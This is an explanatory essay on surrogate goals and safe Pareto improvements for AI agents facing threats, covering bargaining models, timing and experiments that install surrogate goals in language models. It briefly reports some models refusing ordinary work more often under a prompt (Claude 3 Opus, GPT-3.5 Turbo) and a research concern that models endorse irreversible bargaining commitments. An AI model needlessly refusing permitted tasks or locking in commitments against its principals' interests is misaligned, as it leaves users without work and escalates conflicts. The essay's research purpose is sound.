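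The target may have to accept some of this risk, because he doesn't know exactly how much the threatener would lose by carrying out each threat. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models the problem with a threatener who privately knows what she gains or loses by carrying out either threat. She might even gain on balance, for instance by earning a reputation for following through. The target can't rule this out, so he has to take her threats seriously.

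Alice chooses whichever threat she would lose less by carrying out. Bob's gain from the surrogate goal is therefore the harm he would suffer, multiplied by the chance that she would carry out a threat and the chance that she would choose the surrogate one. But the surrogate goal also weakens his bargaining position, because Alice can hold out for more when she loses less from his refusal. Baumann used the Nash bargaining solution to estimate that Bob's concession grows by half the reduction in her loss, or by less if her threat isn't fully credible.

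In his worked example, the threatener's payoffs from the two threats are independent and normally distributed, with the same standard deviation. The table uses his formulas for a fully credible threat, and its unit is one standard deviation of either payoff.

| Average saving from the surrogate threat | Chance that she chooses it | Average extra concession |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 |
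| 2 | 92% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 |

With no discount on average, half of all threats still target the original goal, and Bob loses something because only the threateners who gain by switching do so. Each increase in the discount deflects fewer additional threats than the last. If the original threat would do 100 units of harm and the threatener would carry it out 5% of the time, a discount of 2 is the best of the four, with a net gain of about 3.6, compared with about 3.4 for a discount of 3. Baumann concluded that Bob can't have both a negligible loss and a high chance of deflection. For some values no surrogate goal is worth adopting, though one may well be if the threatened harm is very large.

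The model doesn't directly address timing, but it implies that information is valuable. If Bob halved his uncertainty about the threatener's costs, he could get the same chance of deflection with half the extra concession. Adopting a surrogate goal early may not provoke a race, but it means setting the discount with less knowledge of who will make threats.

The threatener is uncertain too. She may know roughly how much Bob cares about his business but have little idea how his agent will react to burning money. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann 2019) shows that making the surrogate goal look slightly more vulnerable on average may then not be enough to redirect her threat. In one of the paper's examples, threatening somebody who barely cares is very bad for the threatener, while an extremely vulnerable victim is worth little more to her than a fairly vulnerable one. Suppose she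 knows exactly how vulnerable the original goal is, but thinks there is about a one in three chance that her central estimate for the surrogate goal is wrong by a factor of 2.7 or more. She will switch only if the surrogate goal seems, on average, more than 2.7 times as vulnerable as the original, which would seriously weaken Bob's position. A threatener who profits most from the occasional very vulnerable victim would not need that margin, and Baumann doesn't claim to know which kind of threatener is more realistic.

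### Threats and losses that remain

A surrogate goal doesn't deflect a threatener who wants the harm itself. Suppose the advertisements would also win Alice customers worth 4, reducing their net cost to 6. Threatening to run them is now worth 15.6 to her, and she will burn money instead only if that costs her less than 6. If the advertisements would earn her more than they cost, she will want to run them whatever Bob does.

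A threatener might also target the surrogate goal and the original goal at once. Baumann noted that this can happen even if the agent cares more about its surrogate goal than its original one, because the threatener may want to make the biggest threat she can. He suggested a surrogate goal that can be violated to any degree, such as preventing the creation of platinum spheres, where larger spheres are worse. She could then make a bigger threat by threatening to create a larger sphere, without adding a death threat.

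Surrogate goals are also harder to use against threats that affect several people at once. A threat to kill someone puts pressure on that person's relatives too. If each family member has adopted an unrelated surrogate goal, a surrogate threat puts pressure on only one of them, so the threatener may still prefer the death threat. To avoid this, the family would need surrogate goals that overlap in the same way as their original concerns. Baumann considered this a difficult coordination problem, partly because individuals might do better with a different surrogate goal from the one that suits the group.

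Even when deflection works perfectly, Bob still expects to lose 18 in concessions. A commitment to refuse could prevent that loss too. He loses 100 if Alice runs the advertisements anyway, so refusing is better if the chance of that is below 18%. But she is more likely to have already bound herself to running them if she anticipated his commitment.

The race over demands also continues. Suppose that, in the earlier game with the 60% demands, the AIs' makers make any fight harmless, worth 0 to each side instead of −50, but the AIs still treat it as −50. They still fight 1% of the time, and each side's expected payoff rises only from 49 to 49.5. Both AIs are still tempted to commit before they hear from each other, and the improvement lasts only if harmless fights don't make the AIs, or the people who instruct them, bolder.

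## The case for adopting a surrogate goal before making demands

Making conflicts harmless is an improvement only if it doesn't lead anyone to start more of them, which depends partly on the order in which the parties make their decisions. In the post *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, which DiGiovanni discusses in the 2026 agenda, Oesterheld writes that it is important to "first adopt surrogate goals and only then decide whether to make other commitments". He says this while trying to repair a weakness in the argument for using surrogate goals at all.

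### Why not a third strategy?

The usual argument for a surrogate goal compares it only with leaving the agent unchanged. In his quarrel with Alice, Bob expects to lose 58 if he changes nothing and 18 if he gives his agent a surrogate goal. But he could also commit the agent to refusing every threat, in which case he would lose nothing if Alice hasn't bound herself yet and 100 if she has. He can't decide whether to prefer the surrogate goal to that gamble just by comparing 18 with 58.

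An SPI leaves everyone at least as well off as their default strategies would, but that alone doesn't explain why anyone should choose the improved default over some entirely different strategy. This problem is called the justification gap.

The same problem arises for the two countries that want the desert. The SPI raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1, but Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that countries able to calculate such figures could instead agree on another mix of efficient outcomes that beats the default. For instance, they could hold a lottery that gives one country a 60% chance of getting the desert and the other a 40% chance. This is worth 1.2 to the favoured country and 0.8 to the other, so both do better than the default of 0.75, and the favoured country also does better than under the SPI.

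Oesterheld and Conitzer rule out this possibility by assuming that the countries can't or won't estimate how their commissions will behave. That is reasonable for a first model, but most negotiators have at least a rough idea of how tough their own side is, and that may be enough to make a third strategy tempting.

DiGiovanni states the problem in terms of the games the delegates might play. The SPI guarantees that one particular set of altered payoffs is better for everyone than the true payoffs, but not that it is better than every other set. A country could, for example, tell its commission that war is only a third as bad as it really is, so that the commission demands the desert more often.

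### Deciding in two stages

One solution Oesterheld considers is "decision factorization", which means splitting the decision into parts. Bob would first decide only whether to give his agent a surrogate goal. The agent would then decide what to demand and how to respond to threats.

At the first stage, Bob has only the two options that the argument for SPIs compares. Other strategies come up only later, when the agent choosing between them minds the burning of 100 dollars as much as it minds the advertisements. That agent might still refuse every threat, but then it would presumably have refused real threats without the surrogate goal too.

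However, Bob can look ahead. If he thinks Alice is unlikely to have bound herself, he may prefer to skip the two stages and commit his agent to refusing. Splitting the decision shows that a surrogate goal is worth adding if an agent that cares about it will settle everything else, but not that Bob should leave everything else to such an agent.

Bob's best reason to adopt a surrogate goal before making demands is that other parties will be watching. DiGiovanni expects an agent's counterparts to take part in an SPI only if doing so doesn't encourage the agent to demand more. Bob will find it hard to reassure them if he still controls the demands and knows that conflict can no longer hurt him.

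DiGiovanni also describes another way to close the gap, which is to find a change that improves any strategy. If Bob favours some third strategy, he can then apply the SPI to that one. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé attempted this in 2024 with their broader definition of an SPI. But even if everyone would gain from all making such a change, each party might hesitate to make it for fear that the others would then bargain harder. So this solution also depends on how an SPI affects demands.

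### Who has something to lose

DiGiovanni compares the danger to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. An SPI insures the parties against the harm from conflict. If they know this when they choose their demands, they may demand more, even though the SPI itself doesn't change any demand.

An agent that adopts a surrogate goal before its demands are set has what DiGiovanni calls a "stake" in the threats it receives. It regards a threat against the surrogate goal as a real danger, so having that goal gives it no extra reason to provoke one. If the demands are set first, whoever sets them has no such stake.

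Suppose Bob's company could open a second shop worth 25 to him, but doing so would provoke Alice into making the same threat as before. An agent that holds the surrogate goal counts the burning as a loss of 100. It expects to lose 58 from the threat, just as it would if she could only threaten to run advertisements, so it doesn't open the shop. Bob knows the burning wouldn't harm him, so if he decides himself, he expects to lose only 18 and opens the shop. Alice then has to compete with a shop that Bob wouldn't have opened without the surrogate goal.

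The decision-maker's beliefs and goals matter more here than when the decision is made. If Bob had made his plans years earlier, before he had heard of surrogate goals, he would have expected real damage and not opened the shop. The risk arises when a decision-maker knows that conflict will be harmless and also doesn't mind conflict.

### The 60% game with harmless fights

The game in which two AIs can each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource shows how much this could matter. As before, each AI gets 50 if both wait and −50 if both commit and fight. If only one commits, it gets 60 and its rival gets 40.

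Now suppose that both sides have surrogate goals that make any fight harmless, so that by their original values it is worth 0 to each of them. Let c be the value that whoever sets the demands puts on a fight, and let p be the probability that the rival commits. Committing is worth 60(1 − p) + cp, and waiting is still worth 50 − 10p. The two are equal when

p = 10/(50 − c)

If the people or agents setting the demands value a fight at 0, p is 0.2. If agents that already hold the surrogate goals set the demands, they still value a fight at −50, and p stays at 0.1. The payoffs in the table are calculated using the original values.

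| | Chance that each side commits | Chance of a fight | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No surrogate goals** | 0.1 | 1% | 49 |
| **Surrogate goals, but demands set by agents that count a fight as 0** | 0.2 | 4% | 48 |
| **Surrogate goals first, so that a fight still counts as −50** | 0.1 | 1% | 49.5 |

In the middle row, both sides have made war harmless, and both are worse off as a result. In this equilibrium, each side's expected payoff equals what it would get by always waiting. A side that waits never fights, so it gains nothing when fights become less harmful. But it loses 10 whenever its rival commits, and the rival commits more often when fights are less harmful. The effect grows as the value of a fight rises. If a fight were worth 25 to each side, each would commit 40% of the time and expect only 46.

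This doesn't contradict the definition of an SPI. If both sides committed 20% of the time and their fights were real, each would expect 46, so making the fights harmless improves on the strategies they started with. But they chose those strategies because they expected harmless fights. Without that expectation, they would have committed half as often and done better.

The result in the middle row also depends on both sides judging each other correctly. If each wrongly puts the chance that the other will commit at 5%, both commit whether they value a fight at −50 or 0. Making fights harmless then raises their payoffs from −50 to 0, even if they adopt surrogate goals after making demands. If each instead puts the chance at 15%, the order determines the outcome. Agents that value a fight at −50 both wait and get 50 each, while agents that value it at 0 both commit and get 0 each. In both cases,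 adopting surrogate goals first does at least as well as adopting them late, but adopting them late is sometimes much better than not adopting them at all.

### Participation and foreknowledge

If counterparts will accept an SPI only when it doesn't encourage higher demands, they need a baseline for judging whether demands are higher. DiGiovanni offers two candidates. An agent satisfies participation independence if its demands are the same as if its counterpart hadn't taken part in the SPI. It satisfies foreknowledge independence if its demands are the same as if it had known, before setting them, that the counterpart wouldn't take part.

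An agent's demand can depend on whether it believes its counterpart will take part, without depending on whether the counterpart actually does. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands 60% of a pie whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50% had it known that the counterpart wouldn't.

| | The agent's demand |
|---|---|
| **The counterpart takes part** | 60% |
| **The counterpart doesn't take part, and the agent didn't know this beforehand** | 60% |
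| **The counterpart doesn't take part, and the agent knew this beforehand** | 50% |

This agent satisfies participation independence, because its counterpart can't lower the demand by staying out, but it violates foreknowledge independence, because it asked for the extra 10% expecting conflict to do little harm.

Under participation independence, a counterpart faces the same demand whether or not it agrees to the SPI, so agreeing can't weaken its bargaining position. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé found that when agents commit without seeing each other's choices, this condition and some assumptions about beliefs are enough for each agent to prefer using the SPI.

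The assumptions about beliefs concern counterparts that don't use SPIs. An agent must not expect them to bargain harder against it just because it does. That assumption seems safe if the agent withholds the SPI's benefits from anyone who responds this way, since bargaining harder would then be self-defeating. But DiGiovanni reports an objection from colleagues that an agent that fears exploitation might ignore the details of its rival's offer and react only to crude facts, such as whether the rival uses SPIs at all. It could then bargain harder against every agent that does.

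Foreknowledge independence makes the order of decisions important. In the 60% game, neither side sees the other's decision in time to adjust its own, so each automatically satisfies participation independence, even in the bad equilibrium where both commit 20% of the time. In that equilibrium, however, both violate foreknowledge independence, because each would have committed only 10% of the time had it known that fights would be real. A natural way to satisfy this stricter condition is to let an agent that already holds the surrogate goal set the demands. DiGiovanni therefore thinks that if foreknowledge independence is necessary, surrogate goals are more likely to work only when they precede every other bargaining commitment.

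Whether it is necessary remains disputed. DiGiovanni says that some SPI researchers consider it important but that the precise argument for it is unclear. DiGiovanni also describes its name and formal definition as provisional.

One advantage of adopting a surrogate goal before making demands is that it limits the damage if an SPI isn't used after all. Suppose that one of the AIs in the 60% game thinks there is an 80% chance that its rival will take part, which would make a fight harmless. It then values a fight at −10 and will commit if it thinks the chance of its rival committing is below one in six, rather than one in ten. If the rival doesn't take part, any fight is real. For example, if the AI commits 20% of the time and its rival 10%, the risk of a real war is 2%, twice what it was before anyone thought of SPIs. An AI that satisfied foreknowledge independence would have made the same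 demands as before and not increased this risk.

The equilibrium in which both sides end up with 48 suggests another argument for requiring foreknowledge independence, but not a decisive one. Both sides would do better if neither had anticipated the SPI. But neither can bring that about by staying out of the SPI, since its rival has already chosen how often to commit. Given a rival that commits 20% of the time, a side that stays out does no better when it waits and worse when it commits. Both sides therefore have a reason to wish for foreknowledge independence, but neither has a reason to reject an SPI that lacks it. A side would have a reason to insist on the condition if it could tell whether its counterpart had inflated its demands, and if the counterpart knew this when choosing them.

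### Makers who see the surrogate goal coming

In a 2021 post that the Center on Long-Term Risk includes in its list of work on surrogate goals, Vojta Kovarik objected that people who know about SPIs will change their other choices. He thought the guarantee would hold in a special case where both sides have already sent representatives they can no longer influence, and an unexpected fairy then offers a contract that replaces the worst outcomes with milder ones. In the real world, people can learn about such contracts before they send their representatives.

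In Kovarik's example, a merchant sends caravans through a forest full of bandits. He promises that his caravans will respond to bandits with harmless weapons exactly as they respond to bandits with real ones. He hopes the bandits will then switch to harmless weapons. The payoffs to a caravan are as follows.

| | Bandits with real weapons | Bandits with harmless weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **The caravan gives in** | 3 | 4 |
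| **The caravan resists** | −2 | 9 |

When all the bandits carry real weapons, the merchant tells his caravans to give in. Once more than half of the bandits have switched, he does better on average by telling the caravans to resist everyone. He has kept his promise, because the caravans still treat both kinds of bandit alike. But the bandits who switched are now worse off than if they had kept their real weapons and the merchant had never made his promise, so bandits who foresee this won't switch.

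Kovarik suggested that makers might come to favour tougher representatives without realising why. If toughness varies at random and makers copy the representatives that earn the most, representatives will become tougher without anybody intending it.

In the discussion of the post, a commenter argued that the merchant should make a stronger promise: to work out how his caravans would respond if only real weapons existed, and then stick to that response. This is close to foreknowledge independence, whereas the weaker promise resembles concession equivalence. Kovarik agreed that the stronger promise would solve the problem but had no idea how to make it. Once SPIs are in use, a world without them may differ in so many ways that nobody can say what the merchant would have done there.

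Oesterheld replied that he was aware of the problem and considered it important. In a remark that DiGiovanni also quotes, he imagined instructing an AI in 20 years to manage his resources. He said it would be a problem if knowing that he would use surrogate goals changed many of his decisions before then, including how he trained his AI systems.

However, he thought it was easy to find cases where the problem doesn't arise. An agent that modifies itself immediately will make all its later decisions under its new goals, so there is no interval in which to exploit the change. The parties can also apply an SPI to a single isolated interaction. Suppose that two people send lawyers to negotiate and sign contracts that pay each lawyer according to the altered payoffs. The lawyers may know that some of the losses are fictitious, but they still have to avoid them to be paid, so a lawyer has a reason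 to ignore a client who begs him never to give in.

Oesterheld noted that a client might still cheat by hiring a more aggressive lawyer for the occasion. He thought this would worry him less if people used their regular lawyers, and he doubted that clients could easily tell how aggressive a lawyer is. Kovarik suspected that people are better at picking aggressive lawyers than they realise.

Both of Oesterheld's examples leave the makers little opportunity to act on their knowledge of the SPI before it takes effect. If that is why they work, Kovarik's objection is an argument for adopting a surrogate goal early rather than giving up on one. The objection also suggests that makers should measure the delay before adoption from the day they begin to expect a surrogate goal, which may be long before any negotiation. A company that plans to add one to its AI system in five years has five years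 in which to train a bolder system or enter riskier disputes.

The company's staff don't acquire the surrogate goal themselves, however early they install it in an AI system. They can only hand decisions to the system, and DiGiovanni lists as an open question which bargaining decisions they would need to hand over. Installing the goal achieves little if the board still decides how aggressively the system negotiates.

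Full delegation might also make surrogate goals easier to verify. The existing results on SPIs require each party to verify how the other would have behaved under different commitments. DiGiovanni asks whether makers could avoid this requirement by giving an AI a surrogate goal and delegating to it completely, since counterparts might then need to verify only the change of goal. If so, surrogate goals could work where other SPIs fail, and getting their timing right would become a priority.

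### Threats already made, and the cost of moving second

Even if nobody inflated any demands, Bob could adopt the surrogate goal too late, because Alice may already have bound herself to running the advertisements. He has to install the goal in his agent early enough for her to confirm it before she binds herself. If she needs ten days to verify his agent's new goals and will bind herself in a month, he has about 20 days to install it.

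Conflict may also begin before anyone has adopted an SPI. DiGiovanni credits Oesterheld and Sauerberg with this point but gives it less emphasis in the agenda, because asking developers not to rule out SPIs is less controversial than asking them to actively prioritize them.

A less obvious danger is that the other side may lose interest in an SPI once it has committed. Most published theory assumes that the parties commit without seeing each other's commitments. DiGiovanni reports that unpublished work at the center suggests the core argument holds without this assumption, but wants to check this more carefully because a party that moves first may be able to influence what the others do. If SPIs are harder to make attractive after one party has moved, a party could lose the chance of one by moving second.

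The numbers for Bob and Alice suggest how this might happen. Before Alice binds herself, the surrogate threat is worth 0.4 more to her than the real one, which is her reason to cooperate. That extra 0.4 would make up for a drop of about one percentage point in the agent's chance of giving in, so she can tolerate a little doubt about whether the agent takes the surrogate threat seriously.

If she binds herself before Bob acts, she is certain that his agent will give in and pay her 30. She then expects never to carry out the threat, so a cheaper way to carry it out is worth nothing to her. Even if she had left herself a way to change her commitment, the slightest suspicion that the agent might resist the surrogate threat would be a reason not to change it. And if the agent has meanwhile bound itself to refuse, Bob suffers the real advertisements.

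These reasons for haste complicate attempts to discourage hasty commitments in general. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether AI models endorse irreversible commitments that would rule out SPIs, but it warns that interventions against this behaviour might "excessively delay" commitments that would support SPIs. A model that has learned to put off every binding decision would also put off adopting a surrogate goal.

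## What can go wrong when a surrogate goal is adopted too early

A company that installs a surrogate goal as soon as it can may find that rivals don't believe the goal is real, that the goal doesn't suit the rivals the company ends up facing, or that its agent doesn't behave as planned. If the goal is hard to remove, the company is stuck with it. Waiting would help with some of these problems but would do little for others, because rivals can't start learning about a goal until it exists.

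### Rivals who doubt the goal

Bob's quarrel with Alice gives an idea of how sure a threatener has to be. With a demand of 30 and an agent that gives in 60% of the time, the threat to run advertisements is worth 14 to her, and burning money would cost her 9 rather than 10. Let r be her confidence that the goal is real. If it is a sham, she expects the agent to ignore the burning, so she puts the chance of a concession at 0.6r. The surrogate threat is then worth

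0.6r × 30 − (1 − 0.6r) × 9 = 23.4r − 9

This exceeds 14 only if r is above about 0.98. If she has even a one-in-twenty doubt, she goes on threatening to run the advertisements, and Bob's expected loss stays at 58. She needs less confidence if she loses less by carrying out the surrogate threat.

| Cost to Alice of carrying out the surrogate threat | Confidence she needs before she switches |
|---|---|
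| 9 | 98% |
| 7 | 95% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 0 | 78% |

If Alice is Bob's only rival, her belief therefore doesn't help him until it is strong enough. When she would lose 9 by burning, for example, raising her confidence from 50% to 95% changes nothing, but raising it from 95% to 99% reduces Bob's loss by 40.

This gives Bob a good reason to work on proving that the goal is real, but little reason to delay adopting it. The goal does him no harm if nobody believes it is real, unless he has also made his agent more stubborn about real threats. Alice can't check the goal until he installs it, so if he waits, it may take longer to convince her.

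Watching Bob's agent may never convince Alice that it has the surrogate goal of preventing money from being burned. Baumann notes that observers learn what an agent values largely from what it does. Bob's agent defends his business every day, so Alice has plenty of evidence that it cares about the business. But a surrogate goal shouldn't distract the agent from its work, so ideally the agent does nothing about burning money until somebody threatens to burn some. If behaviour is the main evidence, the agent can't show Alice that it has the goal without being distracted by it. It could campaign for a law against burning banknotes, for instance, but that would waste Bob's money. Baumann suggests that developers might instead build advanced AI systems whose goals are transparent to everyone. Such a technique would help Bob even if it were invented years after he installed the goal.

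Bob can also make up for Alice's doubts by choosing a surrogate goal that she would lose less by threatening. If she loses only 5 by burning, she needs to be just 90% sure. But once she has no doubts, the surrogate threat is worth 16 to her, compared with 14.4 if she lost 9 by burning, so Bob may attract rivals who would otherwise have left him alone.

An early adopter has to set this discount when rivals are most doubtful, and if he can't change it, it will stay larger than necessary after their doubts have gone. He could announce that the discount will shrink as verification improves. But rivals would then do best to threaten him soon, while the discount is still large, and a surrogate goal was supposed to avoid creating that kind of hurry.

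### Rivals whose costs are unknown

Even if everyone believes in the goal, Bob has to set the discount without knowing what it would cost a rival to carry out each threat. In Baumann's model of private information, Alice's threat has force only because she might gain by carrying it out. Bob gives in to a demand R if

R < P × T

where T is the harm he would suffer and P is the chance that she would gain by causing it. If she demands 30 and the harm would be 100, he gives in when he puts that chance above 30%.

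A larger discount deflects more threats but weakens Bob's bargaining position. Baumann's formulas for these two effects can be used to calculate the value of learning more before choosing a discount. Suppose, as in his example, that the two payoffs are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and that the threat is fully credible. There is a 5% chance that the threatener carries out the threat, which would cause Bob 100 units of harm, so he can gain at most 5 units. The table shows Bob's best discount at different levels of uncertainty.

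| Standard deviation of each payoff | Best average discount | Chance that she chooses the surrogate threat | Bob's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 | 65% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 84% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 93% | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 97% | 4.2 |

If Bob starts with a standard deviation of 4 and could reduce it to 1 by waiting, his gain would more than double. Waiting would be worthwhile even with a 50% chance that Alice binds herself in the meantime and he gets nothing. If he starts at 1 and could reduce it to 0.5, he should wait only if the chance of being too late is below about 14%. So a long wait makes sense for somebody who knows almost nothing about his rivals, but not for somebody who wants to perfect a reasonable estimate. (If he could adopt a goal now and adjust the discount later, he wouldn't have to choose.)

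Bob won't necessarily gain this knowledge by waiting. He learns a lot as soon as he knows who his rival is, since a company with a famous brand has more to lose by running a smear campaign than an unknown one. The rest is private, and Alice's past conduct is better evidence of it than her word, because she benefits from a large discount and so has a reason to exaggerate how embarrassing it would be for her to burn money.

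Baumann's other model from 2019 deals with what the threatener doesn't know. It gives each goal a level of vulnerability, which covers how much the target cares about the goal, how much it costs to carry out the threat, and whether third parties would punish her for it. The threatener has an estimate of each level, X for the original goal and Y for the surrogate goal, and a function U that gives the value to her of threatening somebody at a given level. She switches only if

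E[U(Y)] > E[U(X)]

where E stands for the average over everything she considers possible. If she knows both levels exactly, the slightest advantage is enough to make her switch. If U is a straight line, only her average estimates matter. But if there is any chance that the surrogate goal is the less vulnerable of the two, some forms of U will keep her with the original goal even though the surrogate goal is more vulnerable on average.

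Baumann works through cases in which the agent's estimates of vulnerability follow a lognormal distribution, as one would expect if vulnerability is the product of many independent factors. Suppose she knows the original goal's vulnerability exactly but is unsure of the surrogate's. If U grows with the square of vulnerability, this uncertainty favors switching, and she would switch even if the surrogate goal seemed a third less vulnerable on average. For the threatener described earlier, who fares very badly against a target that hardly cares, U is 1 − 1/x, where x is the vulnerability. The surrogate goal then has to look more vulnerable on average by a factor of exp(σ²) before she switches, where σ measures how uncertain she is.

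The margin falls quickly as she learns more. When σ is 1, the factor is about 2.7. At 0.5 it is 1.28, and at 0.25 it is 1.06. So halving her uncertainty removes most of the discount Bob would have to offer.

However, this is Alice's uncertainty about Bob's agent, and Bob can't reduce it by waiting to adopt the goal. She learns how the agent responds to surrogate threats by seeing it face some, or by questioning a copy of it. Baumann thinks that a target can probably influence the threatener's central estimate more easily than her uncertainty, and that perhaps it can't influence either much. Giving rivals a copy to question might be an exception, though they would also learn how often the agent gives in to other threats.

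The two models therefore favor different timing. Bob has a reason to put off choosing a surrogate goal while he knows little about Alice, but he also has a reason to install one early so that Alice, who knows little about his agent, has time to study it.

### Agents that don't behave as planned

Bob's agent may also fail to treat the two threats alike. Tests by Oesterheld and colleagues, who knew of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals, give some idea of how likely this is. GPT-4 wrote the 101 scenarios, and people reviewed each one twice and corrected most of them. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant if the owner refuses. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also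 has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

The tests needed to include pointless threats, because a model that gives in to everything would pass any test of whether it treats threats to burn money like real threats. In preliminary tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The paper suggests that this is because people hardly ever make pointless threats in the text that models learn from. If somebody in such text demands 100 dollars and threatens to bake nine very salty loaves, the writer probably has a reason why the loaves matter. The researchers therefore instructed the models to ignore threats that wouldn't hurt the user.

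They compared four ways to implement the surrogate goal:

- **A single prompt.** It explains surrogate goals, tells the model to treat 1,000 dollars burned exactly like 1,000 dollars spent on hurting the user, and gives about twenty short examples.
- **Fine-tuning.** They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give in to surrogate threats as often as it had given in to ordinary ones, to leave its responses to ordinary threats alone, and to refuse pointless ones. They used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.
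- **Three steps.** This is the procedure described earlier, in which the model responds to a translated version of the threat.
- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This is the same procedure, except that they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to do the translating.

For each scenario, the researchers compared how often the model gave in to the ordinary threat before the change with how often it gave in to the surrogate threat afterwards. They squared the gap and averaged it over the scenarios. Random variation in the answers inflates this average. If a model gives in half the time, two sets of 20 answers will typically differ by about 16 percentage points by chance. The researchers therefore subtracted the part of the squared gap that chance would produce, so some estimates are below zero.

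Fine-tuning matched the two responses slightly more closely than the three-step procedure did, and the methods ranked in the same order across models. The methods also had side effects. To measure one of them, the researchers wrote 1,216 more scenarios in which money might burn but nobody makes a threat. They wanted to be sure that an agent with the surrogate goal wouldn't waste its owner's resources campaigning against artists who burn banknotes to protest capitalism.

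| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when nobody is making a threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Single prompt, model answers immediately** | Poor | Over 10% |
| **Single prompt, model reasons first** | Poor | A little over 5% |
| **Fine-tuning** | Best | About 9% |
| **Three steps** | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

The single prompt also altered how models responded to ordinary threats and lowered some models' scores on general tests. Claude 3 Opus did much worse, mainly because it refused to answer more often, while the similarly capable GPT-4 was unaffected. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on these scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure overall because it has the fewest side effects. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to translate so many threats that they got usable answers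 for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

These results are encouraging, but it is hard to tell whether the match is close enough for Alice, who will tolerate a shortfall of only about one percentage point if burning lowers her payoff by 9. By a rough calculation, if a model gave in half the time in every scenario, 101 scenarios would be too few to distinguish a perfect match from a typical gap of 8 percentage points.

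Squaring the gap also hides its direction, which matters a great deal to Bob. An agent that is too reluctant to give in to surrogate threats only loses him the protection, while one that is too willing makes him an easier target. If his agent gave in to the burning threat 75% of the time, that threat would be worth about 20 to Alice, and Bob would attract rivals who would have ignored him when a threat was worth only 14.

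The models are also old, and developers have since replaced all of them several times. The GPT models date from 2023, Claude 3 Opus came out in March 2024, and the researchers did their fine-tuning in April 2024, two years before the paper appeared. Newer models may well detect and translate threats more reliably. But in the paper, a model's general ability didn't seem to determine whether the single prompt disrupted its other work, so Bob can't count on better models to remove the side effects.

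The experiments involved no bargaining. The models answered one written threat at a time, with two possible responses, and no threatener decided which threat to make or whether to believe in the goal. Every surrogate threat also had an obvious ordinary equivalent, which may not be true in real disputes. For example, if Bob could answer Alice's advertisements with his own advertising campaign, it isn't clear what his agent should do when she threatens to burn money instead. A real threat may also involve a third party whom a surrogate threat would not. For such cases, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

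The three-step procedure may also be harder to use with more autonomous agents. The original threat is easy to hide from a model that sees only one paragraph, but an agent that reads Bob's email could come across it.

Bob can do much of this development work before a rival appears, and he can test the agent before it negotiates over anything important. So the risk of poor implementation is a reason to start the research early and delay only high-stakes use of the goal.

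A surrogate goal has to match what the agent would otherwise do, and if it is trained in too early, the rest of the agent may change afterwards. Suppose Bob trains his agent to give in to the burning threat 60% of the time, and a later update makes it give in to real threats 62% of the time. Threatening the advertisements is then worth 14.8 to Alice and threatening the burning only 14.4, so she switches back to the advertisements. The three-step procedure avoids this problem because, in the last step, the updated model responds to the translated threat just as it would to a real one.

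### Goals that are hard to remove

Bob can edit or switch off the three-step procedure in minutes. A goal that he has trained into the agent's values is harder to correct, because there is no single line to change and retraining may disturb other behaviour. If he has misjudged the discount or made the agent too willing to give in, he would much rather have used the procedure.

But Alice has reason to worry about a goal that Bob can easily withdraw. Once she has threatened to burn money, he could remove the goal and let the agent ignore her. She would then either burn her money for nothing or back down, and he would keep the market. This would save him 18 on average. He could claim he was fixing a fault, which she would find hard to disprove.

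Her confidence r therefore depends on how sure she is that the goal is there now and that it will still be there when the agent responds. If she is 99% sure that it is there and 95% sure that Bob will leave it alone, r is about 94%. That is enough if burning lowers her payoff by 5, but not if it lowers it by 7 or 9. Bob can keep the freedom to correct his agent by offering a larger discount, but this will attract more threats once rivals trust him.

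The procedure has one advantage in credibility, because an auditor can read its instructions and check that the agent follows them. Establishing what a model values by inspecting the result of its training is much harder. So Alice may find it easier to confirm that a rule exists, though she may have more confidence that a trained goal will last. Even a trained goal isn't permanent if Bob still controls the model. Oesterheld and colleagues trained theirs in with one pass through a small set of examples, and Bob might be able to train his out with almost as little effort. To be convinced, Alice would have to know that he can no longer alter the agent. That depends as much on who controls the computers as on how he installed the goal.

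A rule that covers only the agent's response to threats also gives up much of the benefit of adopting a surrogate goal before making demands. When Bob's agent considers opening the second shop that would provoke Alice, nobody has made a threat yet, so there is nothing for the rule to translate. If the agent knows that Alice would only burn money, it opens the shop, just as Bob would have done. The rule's narrow scope keeps the side effects small, but it also gives the agent no reason to care about the threats it provokes. Bob could extend the rule to decisions that might lead to threats, but he would have to anticipate which decisions those are.

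Bob might get some of both advantages by fixing the goal for a limited period. For example, he could send a new auditable subagent, of the kind DiGiovanni describes, to each negotiation. Alice would only need to believe that the subagent's instructions will hold until the negotiation ends, and Bob could correct any faults before sending the next one. This works best for short disputes with a clear end. In a longer dispute, Bob can stall until the period runs out, and Alice, expecting this, may go back to threatening his business.

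## Commitments that wait for, or depend on, what the other side does

Even if Bob gives his agent a new surrogate goal for each negotiation, he has to choose each goal before he knows what Alice has committed to. He might avoid this problem with a conditional commitment, in which he fixes a rule early but the behaviour it produces depends on what Alice has committed to.

### A demand with an escape clause

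In the 60% game, two AIs can each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. If each instead commits to demanding 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment, they discover the clash, withdraw their demands and avoid a fight.

The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this solves the problem. An AI may prefer an unconditional commitment because it expects a rival who sees the escape clause to exploit it by making a high demand. If the AI gives way in any clash, the rival could demand 90% instead of 60%.

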